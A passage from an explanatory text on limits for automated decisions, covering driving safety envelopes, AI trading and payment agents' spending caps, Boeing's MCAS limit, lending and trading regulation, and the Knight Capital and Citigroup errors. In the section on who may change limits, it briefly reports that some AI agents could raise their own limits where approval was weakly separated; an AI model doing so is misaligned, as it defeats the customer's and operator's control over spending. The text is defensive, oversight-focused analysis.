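where v is the speed of the following car, ρ its response time, a the most it can accelerate during that time, and b the braking it can guarantee afterwards. The speed of the car in front is w, and h is the hardest it could brake. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The first three terms are the same as in the cart example, with the response time in place of the interval between checks. The last term is the distance that the front car covers while it brakes, which the following car can also use.

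Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is half a second, and a, b and h are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is about 40 metres, or about 14 metres at half the speed. If a wet road reduces the following car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3, the minimum gap at 20 metres per second rises to 59 metres.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) uses RSS as an example of a provable safety envelope. If every car obeys the RSS rules, one can prove that they never collide, so the developer can let a learning system act freely within the boundary these rules set. However, the proof depends on the inputs. If the front car hits a wall and stops faster than h allows, or if the sensors never detect it, the computed gap is wrong. A fixed speed cap avoids this weakness, but in ordinary traffic it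 would be either too low or too high.

A proof like this also requires a complete model of how the system behaves. Engineers have one for braking cars, but nobody has one for financial markets. Exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a price moves by a set amount. Manheim classes these as heuristic limits because they need no model of the market, which also means they give much less assurance. As evidence, he notes that circuit breakers have not stopped momentum ignition, a form of manipulation in which an algorithm sets off a price movement to profit from others' reactions.

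### Why people set the limit instead of watching each action

Manheim argues that having a person supervise a fast system is impractical. Computers act orders of magnitude faster than people, and people use them largely for that speed, so slowing a system down enough for a person to follow it removes most of the benefit. Yet he also thinks that learning systems need people, because the systems don't detect when their circumstances have changed and opponents can trick them with specially made inputs.

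Manheim proposes a "dynamic safety envelope", in which people adjust the boundary at their own pace and the machine acts freely inside it. His example is software that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from live data. An opponent could post messages that train the software to ban innocent people. Manheim would add a statistical test to detect changes in the suspected bots' behaviour. If it detected one, the software would stop and wait for a review, or leave the new data out of its training until someone had looked at it. The envelope might also limit which kinds of account the software can ban without a person's involvement. A reviewer could compare the change with data from other sources, taking hours if necessary, and wouldn't have to approve each ban. Manheim adds that a regulator or an industry body could set the envelope instead of the operator.

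Manheim said he knew of no such system, and his paper reports no trial of one. The detector is a weak point because an opponent who changed tactics slowly might never trigger it. The argument about speed is much stronger for trading and driving than for lending. A bakery can wait a day for a decision on a $140,000 loan, so a lender has time to let an officer decide every large case, provided officers make these decisions well.

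### What happens at the limit

A fallback must be safe, and whether it is depends on the system's situation. Refusing an order usually leaves a trader's position unchanged, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't simply stop. Its designers need a manoeuvre such as braking gently or pulling over, and they must verify the manoeuvre as well as the limit.

Coinbase refuses any order that would exceed a limit and returns an error message showing how much of the limit remains. Unless the customer has told the agent to stop and ask, it may respond by reducing the order to fit. For example, an agent that tries to spend $400 when $100 remains can then place an order for $100. Coinbase also refuses an order if a limit applies and it can't work out the order's value. There is no default limit, so an agent's orders have no cap unless the customer sets one.

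The limits don't apply when an agent cancels an order or closes a position. They also don't apply to an automatic exit attached to an order, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, though they still apply to the order itself. These exemptions are sensible because a cap that stopped the agent from selling a falling asset could increase the loss it was meant to contain. However, they require someone to decide in advance which actions reduce risk. Payments for research data are also outside the trading limits and have their own cap of 5 USDC each (one USDC is a digital token worth about a dollar).

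The limits also differ in how trading resumes. Capacity under the 24-hour limit returns automatically as old orders drop out of the window, but after an auto-stop the agent stays idle until the customer turns trading back on. A busy day can use up a volume limit when nothing is wrong, whereas a 5% loss may mean that the agent is malfunctioning, and an automatic restart would let it keep trading.

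A spending cap does not restrict an agent's other choices. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges, all within budget. The site describes a new system, the Legal Context Protocol, which records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent accepted, and holds unfamiliar or high-value purchases for a person's approval. Circle, the company that issues USDC, lets customers set daily or monthly spending limits on its wallets for AI agents and list which recipients an agent may or may not pay. A faulty agent could still spend its whole budget, but a short enough list of approved recipients would prevent it from sending the money to a stranger.

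### Who may change the number

At Coinbase, only the customer can change an agent's limits, through a login that requires a password and a second form of identification. The agent can read its limits but has no tool for raising them. Researchers have found that some agents could raise their own limits where the approval step was only weakly separated from the agent. The agent should therefore never hold the means to approve a change, and the system enforcing the limit should reject any change that arrives through the agent.

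Several parties may cap the same transaction. For example, a bank can set a lower cap than the one its payment network already places on each transfer. Additional caps help only if each is low enough to stop mistakes. In 2022, Citigroup's limits blocked part of a mistaken order but let the rest through.

Even if the agent can't change the cap, people may change it carelessly. A lender may be able to raise a cap from $100,000 to $400,000 by editing one line of a settings file. By the earlier formula, that edit also raises the number of clean tests the lender needs from 300,000 to 1.2 million, and the file won't show this.

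### How Boeing raised the limit on MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a limit being raised further than its analysis covered. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speeds, so Boeing extended it to those speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

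MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities. Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Under the old limit of 0.6 degrees, a false activation would have ended after about two seconds, before pilots were expected to act, but under the new limit of 2.5 degrees it could last about nine seconds, and pilots had to contain it. The panel also doubted the three-second figure. It cited FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction, and a NASA study in which airline pilots were also much slower than the guidance allowed for.

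The regulator's engineers had little chance to object. The panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the expansion, and that the documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of MCAS's limits of authority. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, adds that FAA flight-test staff knew about the increased range but the certification engineers, who assessed the risk, did not. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* includes an FAA spokesman's defence of the decision. He said the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be fast cruising, and that low speeds often call for larger control movements. That is true when MCAS activates correctly, but a larger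 limit makes a false activation worse.

MCAS also capped each action but not the total. The FAA (2022) explains in its review of the redesigned aircraft that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. When a pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switch and let go, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. The stabilizer could travel 4.2 degrees in that direction before reaching its physical stop, which would take seven uncorrected activations of 0.6 degrees but only two of 2.5 degrees.

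Boeing's redesign after the accidents limits the stabilizer's final position instead of the size of each movement, so that the pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. MCAS now activates only once each time the nose rises too far. The software also compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. According to the FAA, Boeing also added a checker of the kind described above, a monitor that detects and stops faulty stabilizer commands from the flight computers without relying on the pilots' reactions.

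The old limit might not have prevented the crashes. The software relied on a single sensor, the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS, and even under that limit, repeated movements of 0.6 degrees would have added up. But the panel believed that closer FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

### Testing the cap itself

Boeing had tested false activations in a simulator, but only up to the 0.6-degree limit that applied at high speed. It did not simulate the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repetition and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one. The tests also moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots in the simulator never faced the warnings and conflicting instrument readings that a bad sensor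 causes.

A lender can avoid similar mistakes with fairly little effort. Its engineers should send the live system test applications for exactly $100,000 and for a cent more, along with some in which the amount is missing, negative or in another currency. They should also send several at once. Suppose two orders for $600 arrive together under an unused daily limit of $1,000. If the software checks both before recording either, it will approve $1,200, and tests that send one order at a time won't reveal the error. Whenever the lender raises the cap, the engineers need to repeat the tests at the new amount and confirm that a referred case reaches the person who is supposed to receive it.

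They must also keep testing the cap, because one that the system rarely reaches can stop working without anyone noticing. If faults disable the cap λ times a year on average and engineers test it every τ years, the chance that it is out of order at a random moment is about λτ/2, assuming each test finds any fault and engineers repair it at once. For a cap that breaks once every two years on average, monthly tests leave it out of order about 2% of the time, and daily tests about 0.07%. To reach the 1 in 10,000 chance of failure in the earlier example, the lender would have to test the cap every three and a half hours, which is practical only if the tests run automatically.

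## What the rules for lending, trading and payments require

Regulators have reason to restrict automated decisions both to protect the firm, which a single very large loan or many mistaken orders can ruin, and to protect the person each decision affects. A value threshold limits the money the firm has at risk but does little to protect that person.

Suppose a cleaner asks for €600 to repair the car she drives to work, and the lender's model wrongly refuses her. If the lender would have earned 3% on the loan, it loses €18, while she may lose her job. If the lender reviews only loans above €100,000, or even above €1,000, nobody will check her application. To protect her, a rule would have to apply to refusals of any amount.

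Reviewing every refusal would be expensive, though. The lender in the earlier examples receives a million applications a year, and about 40 a day exceed its cap. If its model refuses 30% of the rest, officers would have nearly 1,200 refusals a day to check. If officers check only when an applicant asks, and 2% of refused applicants ask, they would have about 24 a day. Most laws that protect applicants give them a right to ask for human review, so the protection depends on applicants knowing about that right and using it.

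### European guidelines on automated lending

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for the EU's banks, does not set a maximum size for automated loans. Its *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2020) require each bank to identify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. *Publication alert*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, adds that a bank's use of models must suit the size and complexity of the loan and the type of borrower. The bank also needs procedures for overriding a model and escalating a case. *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, includes this requirement and lists expert judgement and "quantitative limits" among the controls.

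One bank could therefore cap automatic approvals at €20,000 and another at €1 million, and both could comply if they could justify their figures. National supervisors must apply the guidelines or explain why they don't, and banks must make every effort to follow them. In its *Explanatory note on guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, the EBA lists fewer bad loans and fair treatment of consumers as aims. A cap on automatic approvals mainly helps to reduce bad loans.

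AFME, a trade body for firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, argued in *EBA Consultation on Draft Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2019) that the EBA's draft was too prescriptive. It said that requiring every bank to collect the same documents and apply the same criteria would standardise credit decisions and harm competition. It also said that staff would lose their skill in judging borrowers as banks turned to automated decisions, and that riskier borrowers or unusual projects might get no credit.

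This is plausible, although AFME's members also had an interest in avoiding the cost of rebuilding their systems. AFME didn't oppose automation, but seems to have worried about rules that make loan officers follow fixed steps mechanically. It complained that the draft gave too little thought to automated models, and wanted banks to be free to use them once back-testing (checking past predictions against what happened) had shown that they were robust and prudent.

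The EBA made several concessions. It separated the requirements for small and larger businesses, removed a list of financial ratios, and made the annexes optional reference points. It also clarified that banks can use automatic models such as scorecards for small loans if the models meet its governance requirements, but it did not specify the amount below which a loan counts as small.

The EBA refused to let the initial assessment of a borrower depend on how risky that borrower is. Lenders had asked for lighter checks on safer customers, and the EBA replied that a bank has to make the assessment before it takes on a particular risk. This is a good reply, since a lender that checked an applicant less because its model rated her low-risk would be relying on the rating it was supposed to check.

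AFME also suggested dropping the draft's section on new technology in lending, but the final version keeps it and adds a section on models, according to the Open Risk Manual's *EBA Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring*. The contents list in the EBA's *Draft guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* has no separate section on models.

### Limits on the number of approvals

The draft would also have limited how many loans a bank's employees could approve under delegated authority. One lender opposed this in its *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which the EBA published. The lender argued that the number of approvals depends on the volume of business, so a limit would delay customers without reflecting how qualified the staff were. It proposed limiting how long the authority lasts instead, with a review every year or so.

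That argument is strong when a loan officer makes the decisions. Nobody can carefully approve 2,000 loans in a morning, so the working day already limits the damage one person can do. A model has no such limit, and a cap on the number or total value of its approvals would stop it from continuing to approve loans based on the faulty data feed described earlier. The lender's point about delay still matters in setting the cap, because a cap that is too low would hold up sound loans on busy days.

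The same lender wanted a threshold for loans to affiliated parties. It read the draft as requiring a bank's management to approve every such loan, "starting from €1". It called this impracticable and asked for an exemption for small amounts. Lenders thus objected to a threshold where staff could otherwise decide freely, but asked for one where senior managers would otherwise have to approve everything.

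### Guidance for American banks

For 15 years, American bank supervisors worked from a document called SR 11-7, the source of the earlier statement that model risk "cannot be eliminated". In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies still accept that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

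The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A lender's scoring model falls within the guidance, but the code that checks each loan against a $100,000 cap probably doesn't. A bank that follows only the guidance could validate the model thoroughly without ever testing the cap.

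Caps do come up in one situation, when a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it. The Federal Reserve suggests controls for this case, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Such a limit might have to be tight. By the rule of three, a model that a lender has run through only 3,000 tests without an error could still be wrong once in 1,000 decisions. To keep the possible loss over a million decisions within $1 million, the lender would have to cap each automatic loan at $1,000.

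SR 11-7 defined model risk in terms of "adverse consequences", which the new guidance narrows to adverse financial consequences. Under the new guidance, banks should judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of small loans might have low exposure but could still be important because of its purpose, particularly if the bank uses it to meet a legal requirement.

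A different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives applicants some protection. It entitles them to learn why a lender refused them, but not to have a person make the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the research group developed in discussion with banks, gives the example of a lender that automatically approves scores of 700 or more and rejects those below 600. Scores in between may get further analysis. This rule doesn't depend on the loan amount, and someone who scores 590 because of a mistake in her credit record is refused without anyone reviewing her application. The lender's reasons may help her find the mistake, but she has to seek the correction herself.

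### Limits on trading orders

Trading rules are much more specific, because a faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. American brokers often let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Some brokers once allowed this without checking the orders first, a practice called naked access, even though they were responsible for the resulting trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access in 2010 through Rule 15c3-5.

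The rule requires brokers to run automated checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital threshold, even if each order is small. They must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like accidental duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer cannot loosen them to trade faster. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

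The SEC's rule let each broker set its own limits, requiring only that they be appropriate, and didn't require a person to approve large orders. The rule already applied to Knight Capital, an American broker, when the firm's software ran out of control in 2012, so a legal duty to set limits did not ensure that they worked.

The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018. They list the controls a firm must have but let each firm set the numbers. The figures in the last column are illustrative.

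| Control | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced too far from the market | An offer of €15 for a share that trades at €10 |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | 2 million shares at €10, with a limit of €5 million |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many units | 2 million shares at €0.10, with a limit of 500,000 shares |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations | A program that cancels and resends an order hundreds of times a second |
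| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats too often | A 51st purchase by a program limited to 50 |

Limits on value and volume depend on different data, so one can catch an error that the other misses. An order's notional value is its quantity multiplied by its price. If a faulty feed shows a €10 share at €0.10, an order for 2 million shares appears to be worth €200,000 and passes a €5 million limit, although the firm would be spending €20 million. A volume limit below 2 million shares would still block the order because it does not depend on price. Using both limits is a practical way to guard against common-cause failure, and a lender could similarly limit the number of automatic approvals as well as their total value.

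Once a program reaches its execution throttle, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill function, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and staff who monitor trading in real time with alerts that arrive within five seconds. A firm can submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader cannot override the limits alone.

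### The applicant's right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no value threshold for human review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders can automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Where a lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

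A lender's cap can itself trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. If a self-employed baker asks for €140,000 and the software blocks the request because it exceeds €100,000, no person has taken part in the refusal. Cutting the loan to €100,000 arguably raises the same problem, since she doesn't get what she asked for. Referring the request to a loan officer avoids the problem, provided the officer really makes the decision. If the bakery is a company, Article 22 doesn't apply to it, because the GDPR protects only people.

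In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for an applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time, so any person's role in the decision may have been only nominal. Without the ruling, applicants could be left unprotected, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank might not know how the agency had reached the score.

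The Court didn't define how strong the reliance must be. A bank whose officers sometimes depart from the score would presumably be safer than one whose officers never do, but the judgment gives no percentage. It does mean that a human signature is not always enough.

These disputes can involve amounts far below any review threshold a firm would set for its own protection. In a case the same court decided in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the process had actually used her data.

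The EBA told lenders that its guidelines could not cover consumer loans under €200 because the directive then in force didn't. A new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from November 2026, removes that minimum. It also lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when all or part of the credit assessment is automated. This right is broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, and consumers don't have to argue about how much a loan officer relied on a score.

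The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender no longer needs one of Article 22's three justifications unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them object, and involve a person if they ask. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so decisions probably still count as automated when an officer approves every recommendation without reading it.

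The EU AI Act also regulates how the system is designed. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Developers must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, or every loan above a set amount. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

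### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires a person to make some decisions, depending on their effect. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to government departments. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the project, and the score determines which of four levels applies to the system.

| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Who may make the final decision |
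|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | Only a person |

The questionnaire takes account of people's rights, health and economic interests, so a small payment can matter a great deal if its recipients depend on it. At levels III and IV, a person is involved without the applicant having to ask. This removes the main weakness of the European approach, but it also makes the directive expensive to follow for a system that handles many cases.

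A system's level applies to every decision it makes. At level III, a person must make the final decision in even the most trivial case. Software at level II may decide every case, including the rare one that ruins someone. Departments also score their own projects, and a department with enough safeguards can deduct 15% from its impact score. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system with an initial score of 55% could drop to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. The deduction rewards good safeguards, but it also gives a department that is short of staff a reason to score itself generously.

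### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, uses both triggers in one set of proposed rules. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) proposes that firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls, including human oversight. The proposal sets no monetary amounts.

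ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, objected to complexity as a main factor. It argued that a simple model can seriously harm customers, while a complex internal tool may do them no harm. This seems right about the size of the harm, but complexity still affects how likely an undiscovered error is, which is why the US guidance treats it as a source of risk.

ASIFMA also asked what MAS meant by a "kill switch". Immediate shutdown may not be feasible for some systems, so the association wanted to know when a firm could instead slow the system down, send cases elsewhere or disable only part of it. Earlier chapters describe the same fallbacks. The association also proposed letting firms put a model into service before they had finished testing it, provided they had tried it on a small scale. By the arithmetic above, a small trial supports only a very low cap,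 and the proposal didn't include a cap.

MAS published its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. ASIFMA had strongly opposed a compulsory AI committee, and The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that firms may rely on existing committees if these provide adequate oversight. MAS also extended its proposed 12-month transition, and the final guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028.

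According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), credit decisions and insurance underwriting need more robust controls because of their effect on customers. MAS wants firms to pay particular attention to AI that could unfairly deny someone a financial product. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm to the firm, its customers or others. By this standard, the cleaner's €600 application needs stronger safeguards than a bank's marketing posters, even if the bank spends far more on the posters.

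MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. In July 2026, it published SAFR, a framework it developed with banks and technology firms. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes SAFR as a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. No action goes ahead until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. This is close to the doer/checker design, but it adds records so that people can later find out what went wrong. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is for agents that make payments, place trades or approve credit, and that it sets out how firms can trigger human review. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie stresses that it creates no supervisory expectations.

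Human review can also be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, warns that requiring approval too broadly can undermine the efficiency automation is meant to bring. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. If that cost rises in line with the number of reviews, halving them would save more than a third of the variable cost. Pan's company sells software to firms that build such systems, and his figure covers a single use. But his suggestion that banks measure how often a review changes the outcome is sensible, because without that number they can't tell whether a review threshold is too low or too high.

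### Payments by AI agents

Card networks have begun to write rules for AI agents that spend their users' money. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer such agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, keep records, and enforce controls that match what the user has authorised. If a user sets a limit of $500, the company must therefore enforce it. The summary mentions no maximum imposed by Visa, so a user who sets a high limit gets little protection from the rule.

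American law often leaves the loss with the user. According to Mondaq, once a consumer gives an agent the login details for her bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even if it went beyond what she intended. If she tells the agent to spend no more than $500 and it sends $5,000, she would probably have to seek the money from the agent's provider, unless she had already told the bank that she had withdrawn the agent's access or the bank had broken its own security procedures. With a credit card, she can also dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

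Banks thus have a fairly weak legal incentive to cap what agents spend, while the companies behind the agents have a stronger one. The lawyers advise those companies to set amount thresholds and to ask the user before an unusually large purchase or one from an unfamiliar merchant. They concede that asking before every purchase would reduce the risk further but make the product less attractive. A threshold also misses some bad purchases. In the lawyers' example, an agent books a flight at an acceptable price that fits every instruction, but the ticket may be useless because it leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

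Some banks have in effect set a cap of zero. Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted AI agents' access to customers' accounts, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial-planning company Wealth.com, supports requiring a person's approval because "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer". This is also a reason to review payments below a value threshold, since a $300 transfer to a fraudster can be as hard to recover as a $300,000 one.

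Banks may also have a commercial motive. An agent could keep moving a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and banks profit from customers who don't do this. Lohrfink himself points out that such an agent would be bad for their business. If banks were worried only about irreversible payments, they could block agents from wiring money to strangers and still let them move money between accounts in the customer's own name. A ban on both kinds of transfer protects the bank's deposits as well as the customer.

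## Case reports of missing and badly set limits

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had limits on its positions but no software that stopped its orders when it exceeded them. The market-access rule already required brokers to block such orders. In 45 minutes that morning, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened.

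### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old routine, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped once the order was filled, so the counter was in effect an output cap. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg had no working limit, but this did no harm while the routine was switched off.

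In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and no colleague checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' orders.

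Each customer order led to an average of about 19,000 trades of about 100 shares each. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because every order looked ordinary and only the total was abnormal. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

These positions built up in a holding account with a $2 million limit. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, a pace that would have exceeded the limit within the first second. Trading continued because Knight hadn't linked the account to any automated control on the firm's total exposure. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it displayed no limits and gave no alerts, so they had to know each limit from memory. The screen also lagged when trading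 was heavy.

Even a high firm-wide limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss. If Knight had blocked all new orders once its unwanted positions reached $500 million, the block would have come after about three and a half minutes, assuming the positions grew at their average pace. If losses were proportional to positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million. A lower limit would have saved more but might have stopped the firm from trading on ordinary busy days, which would have been costly for a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading.

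The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a check would have needed no dollar figure, because each customer's order sets the limit. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router should never buy 1,001. Knight did check orders before they reached the router, but those checks couldn't catch a fault inside it. Knight also limited how far an order's price could differ from the market's, but this limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were.

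Knight also had a warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to investigate, but nobody acted on the emails. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and had no procedure for using the information, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

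Once trading began, Knight's technicians tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, presumably because they suspected it was the cause. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If an automatic stop had already halted the orders, the technicians' mistake would not have added to the loss.

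Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, when the market-access rule took effect. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it could not show that one was missing. In October 2011, a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't check whether it could block mistaken orders from any source.

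When the SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million penalty, an SEC enforcement official said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component of each system malfunctioned. That is sensible but hard to do thoroughly, and few people would have thought to ask about a routine that had been idle for nine years. A limit on total exposure doesn't require anyone to predict which component will fail.

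### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading company had far more checks than Knight, and some of them worked. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had separate boxes for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

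The trader checked one field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind it was down, and the software used −1 in place of the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the other 646 as soft warnings. The pop-up showed only 18 lines at once, so reading the whole list would have taken another 39 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

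One of those warnings came from Citigroup's soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, which was less than twice what the trader intended to sell. Market data was missing here too, so the warning showed only that the software couldn't find the basket's value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. Missing data therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning best suited to catch the mistake, a common-cause failure. Coinbase's rule of refusing any order it can't value would have stopped the basket here.

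The last screen before trading did show the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader may not be solely to blame, because traders at Citigroup had practice in dismissing its pop-ups. After a smaller incident on a London trading desk in November 2020, a trader said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors also found that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. One incident at one bank doesn't show how often people override such warnings in general.

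### Where the $444 billion went

The FCA (2024) gives two sets of figures for the Citigroup order because two systems blocked parts of it in turn. The first system, where the trader entered the order, stopped $248 billion and passed on $196 billion. The second, which carried out the trades, rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. That brought the total blocked to $255 billion and left $189 billion. The FCA's press release gives the final figures, and its penalty decision gives both sets.

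| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Orders that the hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders that reached the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system rejected at once | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders that began trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Orders that the system suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
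| Orders still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last two values add up to about $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion above them. This gap matches the amount Citigroup had sold by then, but rounding could also explain it.

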